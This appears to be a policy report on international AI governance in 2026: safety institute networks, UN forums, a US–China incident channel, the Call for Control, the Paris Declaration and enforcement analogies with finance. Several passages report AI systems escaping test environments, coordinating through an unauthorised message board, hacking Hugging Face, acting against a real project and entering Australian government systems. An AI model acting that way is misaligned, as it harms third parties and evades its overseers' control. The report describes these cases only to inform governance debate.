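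*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published under the network's new initials, NAAIMES, is a manual for third-party evaluators who run existing tests and let software grade the answers. It recommends deciding what to measure before choosing a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions. It also recommends checking whether the benchmark is too easy to separate the best models and whether a model may have seen the answers in training. If an AI model does the grading, evaluators should compare a sample of its grades with human ones.

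The manual's most specific advice is about tuning. Evaluators often adjust their prompts until a model performs well, and a score reported on the same questions will be too high. The manual therefore recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets. With a 200-question benchmark, an evaluator might explore with four questions, tune the prompts on 150 and keep the last 46 for the final score. The manual also advises running each question several times, reporting the margin of error, keeping full logs, and looking for signs that the model cheated or noticed that it was being tested.

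The manual leaves out much of what most worries governments about frontier models, including agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, how likely a model is to misbehave, and how much it could help someone do harm. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) promises further guidance, particularly on agents. Automated tests were a sensible place to start because new evaluators tend to run them first, but they were also the subject the members had least to disagree about.

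The United States no longer chairs the network, but its influence on the text is easy to see. The text builds mainly on a NIST draft, and NIST said in February that the emerging consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work.

### Budgets and the right to see a model

The members' resources differ widely, and their published budgets are hard to compare. Britain gave the taskforce that became its institute an initial £100 million. The US Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024, and Canada promised C$50 million over five years. According to Adan and colleagues, Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but there is no public evidence that it has its own computing power. Each member pays for its own part in joint work, so the institutes with the most staff and computers tend to lead it.

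The network's members have different legal powers. Britain's institute depends on voluntary agreements with companies, and its founding documents rule out a regulatory role. CAISI's work on standards is also voluntary. The AI Office, which represents the EU in the network, is part of the European Commission. The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models and, since August 2026, fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

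Supporters of the voluntary approach argue that developers share more with scientists than with regulators. Pralle and colleagues report that German interest groups wanted the new institute kept separate from the regulators for this reason. The supporters may be right about early access, since companies have given UK AISI unreleased models without being legally required to. However, companies can withdraw this access at any time.

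### The incident at the British institute

In late July 2026, an Anthropic model that UK AISI was testing acted against a real software project outside the test. The institute noticed after three days, told the developer concerned and disclosed the incident in early August. Jeremy Kahn, *Fortune*'s AI editor, used the incident to begin a wider criticism in *A troubling recent rogue AI incident is just one reason* (Kahn, 2026). He asked why the institute had not watched the model more closely and called for a parliamentary inquiry. A week before the incident, the institute had told him that it was studying a similar one at OpenAI.

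The institute deserves some credit for finding and disclosing the problem. But it publishes findings about the safety of other organisations' models, and its judgement is worth less if its own controls are poor. Nobody in the network is responsible for examining members' testing practices, whereas the task force's assessors come from governments that undergo mutual evaluation themselves.

Kahn's second criticism is more fundamental. AI companies often report that UK AISI found risks in a model and that they then added safeguards, but the institute does not say publicly whether those safeguards are sufficient. Kahn suspects that it fears losing access to the models. He gives no example of a company threatening to withdraw access, and the institute's limited mandate could explain its silence just as well. Either way, readers of a company's safety report may assume that a government has approved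 the model when it has not.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, lists what outside evaluators need to be credible. They should control what they publish, disclose the terms of their access, and take no payment that depends on their findings. The letter is about evaluators who work inside AI companies, but the first two conditions suit government institutes equally well. The network's manual covers method but not evaluators' independence.

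Kahn also reports that Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, has abolished the department that housed the institute and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office under a new director, Henry de Zoete. The institute has thus survived a change of prime minister and the loss of its parent department within a year of becoming the network's coordinator.

### Modest enough to last

The network's survival can be read as a success for modest technical work. All ten founders are still members, although the United States changed its government and its AI policy within months of the first meeting. The network has since met in Vancouver, San Diego and Seoul. Little of its work gives a government reason to leave. A method for splitting test questions, for example, threatens no company and needs no parliament's approval. By contrast, the missile regime's guidelines restrict what members can sell,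 and its members have been unable to agree on a chair.

The less flattering reading is that the network has no standard it can hold anyone to. The Financial Action Task Force had done much more this soon after its founding.

| Question | Financial Action Task Force, late 1991 | The network, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join? | Ten new members had joined the sixteen founders | The ten founders only |
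| Who checks performance? | Members reported on themselves, and the first three had volunteered for mutual evaluation | Nobody |
| What follows failure? | Criticism from other members | Nothing, since members have no duties to fail in |
| Who outside adopts the rules? | Few; regional affiliates came later | Any evaluator that chooses to use the manual |
| What keeps the body alive? | A fixed mandate and a small secretariat at the OECD | The institutes' own staff and money, with Britain coordinating |

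The comparison is a little unfair, because governments already knew what a law against money laundering should contain, while nobody yet agrees on how to measure the risks of an AI agent. The institutes have to agree on a testing method before they can set a common standard. If small differences in prompts and settings can give two institutes different scores for the same model, as happened in the pilot, a developer could blame any bad result on the test.

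Even so, the second reading better describes the network's authority today. The members have agreed on how to test models, but not on what standard a model must meet or what a government must do when a model fails. The network has lasted because its aims are modest, but those aims have also kept the members from asking anything of one another. The planned guidance on agents will show whether they can agree on something harder. The network's methods would matter most to developers if the European Commission used them in its own evaluations, because the Commission can fine a company and the network cannot.

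## The United Nations forums on AI and the US–China channel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting on AI governance, both open to all members. The network of AI safety institutes, by comparison, has ten members. China, which belongs to neither that network nor the Global Partnership on AI, supports both UN forums and has founded an organisation of its own. The American government distrusts global governance of AI, but in September 2026 it agreed with China to open a direct channel for AI incidents.

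### A panel that may not prescribe

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who serve three-year terms as individuals, not as government representatives. The rules are in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution that states adopted without a vote. The Secretary-General recommends forty candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates and members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their independence.

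The panel elects two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

The panel's job is to summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. It must produce one report a year that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. The resolution gives it no power to test a model or to demand information from a developer, so it depends on what companies, universities and safety institutes choose to publish. Military AI is outside its remit.

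The resolution also provides no dedicated money. UN staff support the panel and the yearly meeting "within existing resources", and the Assembly encourages governments, companies, foundations and other donors to contribute voluntarily. The UN must make the contributions public. An AI developer could therefore help pay for the panel that assesses its products, with disclosure as the main safeguard. The Financial Action Task Force, by contrast, is funded by compulsory dues from its members.

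The panel published its first findings, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, on 1 July 2026 after about three months of work. According to IISD, a think tank that follows UN meetings, the panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The co-chairs called the report a common baseline for all governments, including those with no AI industry, according to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded.

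In September the panel also responded quickly to a specific event. It published a brief on AI agents that described how a group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that the agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. The panel's official scientific account came two months after the incident, which is fast for the UN but slow for a government trying to contain an attack.

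### What the Geneva Dialogue produced

The other forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its subjects include safe AI, human rights, open-source models and the lack of computing power and skills in developing countries. Delegates share experience and discuss cooperation, but the resolution does not give them the power to set rules. Two co-chairs appointed by the Assembly's president write a summary each year.

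The first full session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. 每日经济新闻's *首届全球人工智能治理对话在日内瓦举行* (2026) puts attendance at about 1,500. If every UN member had spoken for five minutes, the speeches would have taken sixteen hours, or two full working days.

The results were correspondingly general. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports calls for an inclusive and collaborative system and for a move from abstract ethics to practical measures, but mentions no government commitments. In an interview with UN News (2026) around the time of the session, Ressa said that no country could deal with the technology alone and asked of the UN, "will its Member States move?"

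The co-chairs of the next session, in New York in May 2027, have the harder task of holding talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. Those will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that both forums come from. At that review, in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, states may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. The task force faced similar decisions for its first thirty years, but by its first renewal it had agreed on standards and begun checking its members.

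### The states that belong to no club

In *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), the UN's advisory body on AI examined seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. It found that seven countries had taken part in all of them, while 118, mostly in the global South, had taken part in none. The seven countries must be the members of the G7, because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers.

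That count is now two years old, and the gap has narrowed only a little. The Hiroshima Process Friends Group had sixty-nine countries in August 2026, so about 124 UN members were still outside it. The institutes' network, which works on testing, covers thirty-five states even if every EU country counts as a member, leaving 158 outside.

Governments outside the clubs have become interested in AI. Speakers raised it in 128 of 194 statements in the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. The UN's summary listed control, accountability and fair access as the main concerns. The long passages on computing power and training in the 2025 resolution reflect the concern about fair access.

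Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the panel, told the Geneva session that countries of the global South generally lacked the capacity to evaluate models, audit their safety and write standards (王 and 陈, 2026, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*). He was also promoting China's training programmes, but his point is consistent with the network's record, in which Kenya wrote test questions and Singapore ran them.

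### Four briefers and five permanent members

The Security Council met on 23 September 2026 to discuss the dangers of frontier models, with the French foreign minister in the chair. The Council had debated AI before, but the Center on International Cooperation calls this the first Council meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. France argued that AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, which would bring AI within the Council's job of keeping the peace. The General Assembly's exclusion of military AI applies only to the panel and the Dialogue, not to the Council.

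The four invited speakers were Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. They disagreed about how open AI development should be, but all four wanted better reporting of incidents, as Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) records:

- Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism.
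- Altman asked for fast systems to report and classify incidents, and for secure channels through which governments and technical experts could share emerging threats.
- Amodei wanted governments to notify one another of incidents that matter to global security. He also proposed narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways to verify that states keep them.
- Delangue, whose company had been the victim in July, suggested that companies should have to share the full record of what an agent did.

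Altman also told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The four agreed even though their commercial interests differ. Hugging Face depends on openly shared models, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best ones closed.

The governments were further apart. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress was no reason to press pause, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A year earlier he had told the Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies at global governance, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* recorded. The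 Trump administration prefers to spread its standards by exporting American technology, as CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* explains, and this strategy fits Drezner's account.

Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, said that exclusive "small circles" in technology force countries to choose sides and leave the world with incompatible systems. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with a stronger voice for developing countries, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). This position benefits China, which has a veto in the Security Council and no seat in the Western clubs.

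The European Union has no seat on the Council. António Costa, the president of the European Council, addressed the AI debate there in 2025, but in 2026 the strongest European position came from France. Its foreign minister urged states to write rules together within the UN and create a global mechanism for governing AI. In June, however, President Macron had announced a platform for democracies to write common standards. France may see the smaller group as a step towards the larger one, but it has not yet explained how China would come to accept rules that democracies wrote without it.

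Russia said that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control. The meeting was a briefing, so members did not have to vote. Any resolution with real obligations would have needed the consent of both the United States and China.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

China has also pursued AI cooperation outside the UN. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and on 16 July 2026 twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it there. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the founders. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the signing.

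The organisation's stated purpose is to promote cooperation and keep AI beneficial, safe and fair, in line with the UN Charter. Fu told the Council that it was the first intergovernmental organisation devoted to AI and that any country was welcome. It has a formal founding agreement, unlike the task force, the Financial Stability Board and the missile regime. But a signed agreement does not guarantee authority, and the announced aims do not include setting standards for developers or reviewing members.

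Whether it is a club or a universal body depends on how it admits states. If it accepts every applicant, it could become a smaller version of the UN Dialogue with a permanent home. If China and the other founders choose among applicants, it is a club, and Fu's criticism of small circles applies to it too. So far it mostly gives poorer states another place to ask for training and technology. That could help them a good deal, especially if Japan, through its Friends Group, and the United States, through its AI exports, have to offer more in response.

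### Washington and Beijing agree to talk

Two days after the Council meeting, the White House announced the results of Xi Jinping's state visit. The two governments would hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and open a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one says "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, where the Chinese one says "AI". The governments also agreed to speed up work on communications in a military crisis, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

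Kratsios added on X that the United States still rejected any "globalist scheme of control", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. He evidently objects to institutions that might bind the United States, not to talks with its main rival.

Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), some people compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", but nobody knew what would trigger its use. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the threshold, the staff and the response to an alert were still unspecified in mid-November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expected the November talks to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems,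 but China's public summary did not mention them.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen that month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

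### Why two governments may matter more than a club

The companies with the strongest models are American, and their main challengers are Chinese. An international rule on frontier models therefore works only if both governments apply it to their own companies. The order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June did not need any club's consent. When China, a major supplier, stayed outside the missile regime, its companies went on selling missiles that members had agreed to withhold.

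The channel would help most in an accident. If agents escaped from a test at an American company and entered a Chinese electricity supplier's network, Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American servers and have to decide whether it was an attack. Only the American government could quickly get the developer to explain what the agents were trying to do and how to stop them. No existing club could routinely pass this explanation to China, because China does not belong to the ones where American testers meet. Christopher LaRoche, in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, fears this kind of misreading and argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for raising an alarm.

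The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar gap. They opened their hotline in 1963 but did not agree until 1971 to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. AI incidents will be harder to define, because software fails far more often than nuclear weapons do and most failures harm nobody abroad.

Even a well-defined alert proves little by itself, because a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. Evidence such as the records of agents' actions that Delangue wants companies to share would make an alert more convincing, but those records might reveal how a model works. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could slow even that.

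The channel also does nothing for other countries. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise, and Australia's prime minister disclosed it on the day of the Council meeting. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had seen patients' records. Australia belongs to the institutes' network, but the members have never promised to warn one another of incidents, and a US–China channel would not have helped Australia either.

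The channel is therefore potentially more important than any of the clubs and, at present, less developed than most of them.

| Question | UN panel and Dialogue | World AI Cooperation Organization | US–China channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join? | All states in the Dialogue; the Assembly appoints the panel | Twenty-nine founders; China says any state is welcome | Two states |
| Who checks performance? | Nobody; the panel assesses research, not governments | No review announced | Nobody |
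| What follows failure? | Nothing | Nothing announced | Whatever the other side decides |
| Who outside adopts the rules? | Any government can use the panel's findings | There are no rules yet | Nobody, and others receive no alerts |
| What keeps the body alive? | UN staff, voluntary gifts and a review due from September 2027 | A founding agreement and China's support | The interest of two presidents |

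### Endorsement, competition or a division of work

A universal body can endorse a club's standards, as the Security Council did for the task force. The club writes the rules quickly, and the endorsement gives them reach and legitimacy that the club lacks. No universal body did this for AI in 2026. The panel is not allowed to prescribe anything, the Dialogue sets no rules, and the Security Council is divided. The clubs also have little for a universal body to endorse, since the Hiroshima code is voluntary and the institutes' manual covers only automated tests.

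This obstacle could be overcome. China might accept a precise test for dangerous abilities, as it accepted the missile regime's list in the Security Council in 2006. The American government might also like the idea of UN endorsement more than its speeches suggest, since the institutes' manual builds mainly on an American draft and endorsement would spread American methods.

Clubs and universal forums can also compete for the same governments and issue rival rules. In 2026 there was some competition, mostly between groups of states that each wanted developing countries on their side, and less between the clubs and the UN. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) refers to this contest in its title. China presents its new organisation as a supporter of the UN, and Guterres' presence in Shanghai suggests that he did not see it as a rival. A country can also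 join both the Friends Group and the Shanghai organisation, because neither yet requires anything that the other forbids. The competition would become harmful if each side wrote binding technical standards, since the systems a small country had bought from one side might then not meet the other's rules.

The 2026 evidence best fits a division of work in which the UN assesses the science and includes every state, while the institutes test models. The panel's mandate almost requires this division, because the panel can only analyse existing research. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit, so the UN panel and the process that began with the clubs share a leader. The US–China channel adds the task of handling accidents between the two strongest powers, which neither the UN nor the clubs had taken on.

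Nobody has agreed to this arrangement, however, and it has two weaknesses. The resolution that created the UN forums does not mention the institutes, so the institutes have no duty to send the panel their results, and a company can refuse to let them publish. The arrangement also leaves most developing countries discussing evidence that they cannot check. The regional affiliates of the task force are in a similar position over rules, but their members at least learn the method by evaluating one another.

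The talks on "common understandings" before the May 2027 session are the next chance to connect the two sides. Governments could ask the institutes to share test results with the panel or to train evaluators from countries outside the network. Washington could accept either request without conceding anything to global governance. A request for common limits on what developers may release would be much more likely to draw Kratsios's objection.

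## Proposals for a new AI body, and where its enforcement would come from

On 21 September 2026, two days before the Security Council met on frontier AI, the leaders of Norway and Finland published a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. France followed in November with the Paris Declaration, which companies signed alongside governments, and Britain plans to seek an agreement through the G20 in 2027. The leaders behind these efforts want much of what the financial clubs already have, including common standards and outside checks, but they have not settled who would penalize a developer or government that ignored them.

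### The Call for Control

The Call grew out of text messages between heads of government. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, wrote to Mark Carney of Canada, who agreed within ten minutes. Carney has also proposed a "technology stability" body that would help set norms and limits. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018.

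*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) urges UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems pass agreed capability thresholds. It cites recent cases in which AI systems got round test safeguards and entered real systems without permission. It calls on companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. It also calls on governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.

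The strongest word in the Call is "mandatory," but the leaders addressed it to companies. Only governments can make rules mandatory for companies, and the signatories did not promise to pass any laws.

Reports of how many countries signed differ because more signatures arrived after the launch. The launch list had 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The 22 included Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and two leaders from Finland. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. By 25 September the total was 26, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). The Call is still open to new signatures, so 26 is best read as a minimum.

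The launch signatories came from several existing clubs. Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries to sign, but half of the institutes' network did (Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and, through the Commission, the EU). South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates also signed, as did Kazakhstan, which had helped to found China's Shanghai organisation two months earlier and evidently saw no conflict between the two. António Guterres welcomed the initiative.

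The obvious objection is that the signatories do not control the technology. The United States and China stayed out, and Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. Støre answers that somebody has to begin. He told Zeff and colleagues that some leaders step forward and ask where they can take responsibility, while he hears the American president saying that only beating China matters.

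One precedent for this approach is the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Canada and Norway led the campaign for it in the 1990s, and most of the world joined, though the United States, Russia and China did not. The treaty made landmines disreputable well beyond its membership. But Estonia and Latvia left it in December 2025 and Finland in January 2026, all because they feared Russia. All three have now signed the Call. A treaty that middle powers make without the great powers can last for decades and still lose members when they feel threatened by a state that never joined.

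### What nine companies accepted in Paris

Macron hosted a meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November with about fifty participants, many of them joining by video. The resulting declaration exists in more than one version. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, lists nine governments and nine companies.

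The nine governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, is only on the Canadian list. The Dutch version adds "verification" to the matters on which the signatories want immediate results.

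The first of the signatories' three commitments is to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They promised to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to set up a public repository for them, and they mentioned that the institutes' network could make results easier to compare. If they keep this promise, the UN's scientific panel will have far more material to read.

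Under the second commitment, on responsibility, developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to have a way of shutting models down, even during training and internal use. This goes further than the Call, which deals with testing before release. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July escaped from a test environment, so a rule that applies only at release would have come too late.

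The shutdown promise covers only operations within the developer's control. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. The signatories acknowledged a related danger, that users can remove the safeguards from an open model, but agreed only that addressing it was important.

The third commitment is to share information about incidents and give early warning. The signatories see value in classifying incidents the same way and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, which may matter more than they seem to. A bank supervisor can order a bank to hand over its records, but outsiders have few ways to learn about a model that a company has not released, and often the only way is through an employee.

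| | Call for Control | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch; 26 countries four days later | Nine |
| Companies | None | Nine |
| Outside testing | Mandatory before release | Developers support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Incidents | Shared reporting of serious ones | Common classification and timely sharing, perhaps through a new mechanism |
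| New institution | UN members should explore one | None proposed |
| Penalty for breach | None | None |

Getting the companies to sign probably required softer language on testing. The promise to support independent evaluation must also be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a developer can keep its current access rules.

The United States did not sign, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Google, Meta and China did not sign either, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), and xAI is not listed as either a signatory or a non-signatory. Germany and the European Commission, which had backed the Call, are also missing from the signatories. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and it sets no shared limits on risk.

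The signatories partly addressed enforcement by promising "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under the oversight of those authorities. Enforcement would therefore have to come from national law. That is a reasonable answer in Finland, France and the Netherlands, where the European Commission already has powers over developers of general-purpose models, but a weak one in the United States, where most of the developers are and where the government is not a party to the promise.

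### Britain's year at the G20

Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" under which governments would agree on human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026), published by the think tank Chatham House, similarly recommends that Britain use the presidency to lead on guardrails against the loss of control over powerful AI, and says that it needs the support of the United States and China.

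The G20 is the only one of these settings in which both governments are already members. Its leaders also created a club body, the Financial Stability Board, in 2009. But it decides by consensus, and its members include Russia, which told the Security Council that each state should decide for itself how to control AI. The American government would have to accept in the G20 something it has rejected at the UN. Britain's best reply is that the proposed Compact asks for things Washington has already begun to accept elsewhere. The incident channel with China is a form of incident reporting, and the American testing centre already examines companies' models.

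The G20 acted in 2009 because a financial crisis was under way. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026) concludes that rapid progress on AI governance may become politically feasible only after a crisis. The summer's incidents were a small test of this. Within about two months they helped produce the Call and a Security Council meeting, but no government gave up any control over its own companies. A larger shock might do more, but it might also produce a bad agreement, written in a hurry by whoever was ready.

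Britain will seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from members of parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order is open to question because the British institute still has no legal right to see a model. If the G20 agreed on independent checks next year, Britain would have to start writing the law that its own proposal depends on. The government can argue, however, that a British rule alone would have little effect on developers based in California.

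In September 2025 a group of scientists, former officials and others made a stricter proposal, asking governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. According to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*, they wanted a list of prohibitions, checks that outsiders could audit and an independent body to oversee the agreement. They offered examples of prohibitions but left the choice to governments. Less than a month before the deadline, governments have not agreed on any.

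### Why people want to copy the task force

Advocates of copying the financial bodies start with enforcement, which the autumn's declarations leave open. Shankar proposes the Financial Action Task Force as a model for the Hiroshima Process. Governments would have to take on duties, which the Hiroshima code has never given them, and experts from other countries would assess how well each government supervised its developers and publish the findings. Shlomit Wagman, who led Israel's delegation to the task force, also argued in May 2026 for drawing on its example. Christina Skinner wrote about the financial bodies for Microsoft's 2024 collection on global governance.

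The financial bodies are attractive models for an AI body because they began small and without a treaty. Governments that cannot get a treaty through the U.S. Senate or past China's veto could still start a club next year. The Financial Action Task Force also got countries to change laws they did not want to change, which neither the Hiroshima Process nor the network of AI safety institutes has done.

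Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues worked out the fullest version in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They propose an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies, by setting minimum standards for how governments regulate civilian AI and checking whether each government meets them. Participating states would pass laws banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and would refuse to export specialised AI chips to those countries.

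Suppose Ruritania has no rules for developers and fails the check. A Ruritanian company that sells AI software to hospitals in certified countries loses those customers, and its data centres can no longer buy the best chips. It can regain both only if its government passes the law, so it starts to lobby for a rule it might otherwise have fought. The task force gets a similar result through banks, but Trager and colleagues would write the penalty into law rather than leave it to private firms' judgement.

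A practical advantage of certifying countries is that foreign inspectors would not need to enter a developer's offices or read its code. The developer's own regulator would do that, and the organisation would judge the regulator. Civil aviation already works in much this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration rates other countries' aviation authorities, and airlines from a country that fails cannot open new routes to the United States.

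An import ban is harder to apply to AI than to aircraft. A customs officer can see which airline owns a plane, but not whether an engineer designed a car's brakes with a model from an uncertified country. Trager and colleagues can answer that the ban only has to catch enough trade to matter, and that large sellers of AI services are easy to identify. That is a good answer for software sold directly to customers but a weak one for ordinary goods, because companies would have a strong incentive not to ask their suppliers which models they used.

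### Where the analogy with finance breaks

A grey listing leads to a new law because each step, from the published finding to the banks' lobbying at home, gives someone a reason to take the next. For AI, most of these incentives are missing or discourage the next step.

The finding itself is hard to make, because the institutes' test scores are still easy to dispute and no agreed line separates a safe model from a dangerous one. The task force faced a similar problem. Nobody could measure how much money laundering took place, so it began by asking whether a country had the right laws. An AI club could likewise ask whether developers must report incidents, whether a regulator can demand access to a model before release, and whether anybody has used that power. Lawyers can check these things today. The risk, as in the task force's early rounds, is that countries pass laws and nobody applies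 them.

Secrecy makes it harder to assess whether a country's AI laws work in practice. The law requires banks to record every transaction, so assessors can ask what a bank did about a suspicious one. AI developers decide what to record about a model and whom to tell, so a country could have excellent laws and a regulator who did not know that a company was using an unreleased model to run its own research.

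The economics also differ. In finance, a few centres can easily put pressure on places like Nepal, whose banks need accounts there. In AI, the danger comes from the centres themselves. The few developers that train frontier models are almost all American or Chinese, and the rest of the world depends on them. A Kenyan ministry that cut off an American developer would mostly hurt itself. This is the biggest difference from the task force, whose founders controlled the financial access that others needed.

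A new AI body would have to judge the states with the most power over it. No G7 country has ever been on the Financial Action Task Force's lists. Washington and Beijing could block a finding against them in any club they joined and ignore one from any club they stayed out of. The Financial Stability Board's rules for the largest banks are a slightly better precedent, because its most powerful members accepted them for their own banks.

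Finally, governments want frontier AI for their armed forces and intelligence services, whereas they had no comparable reason to protect money launderers. A government that hopes to use a model against an adversary will not want foreigners to learn what the model can do, and it may excuse the developer from delays that would help the adversary. A similar interest weakened the missile regime's limits when the United States wanted to sell large drones. Neither the Call nor the Paris Declaration has a provision on military AI.

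### Who could do the banks' job

Several groups control something that developers need, and each could in principle take the part that banks play for the task force.

| Lever | Who controls it | In use in 2026? | How a target could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports of AI chips | The United States, with the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan | Yes, mainly to hold back China | Smuggle chips, rent them abroad or make its own |
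| Cloud services | Mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Not to enforce a common AI safety standard | Build data centres or use a provider elsewhere |
| Access to the European market | The European Commission | Yes, with fines since August | Release late or never in Europe, or use the model only internally |
| Insurance | Private insurers | Hardly at all | Go without cover |
| Public procurement | Each government | Separately, with no common rule | Sell to private customers |

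Chip export controls are the most powerful means of enforcement and the least suited to a club. American companies design most of the leading chips, a Taiwanese company makes them, and a Dutch company supplies the machines that print the finest circuits. The United States has restricted sales to China since 2022. These controls slow a rival down but don't reward careful testing, since a Chinese developer would not regain access by adopting the Hiroshima code. They don't affect American developers unless Washington chooses to restrict its own companies. Smugglers have also moved chips through third countries, and every restriction gives China another reason to make its own.

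Washington also has a faster tool than chips. It can issue an order like the one that took two Anthropic models off the market in June. Other governments have no say in when it does so.

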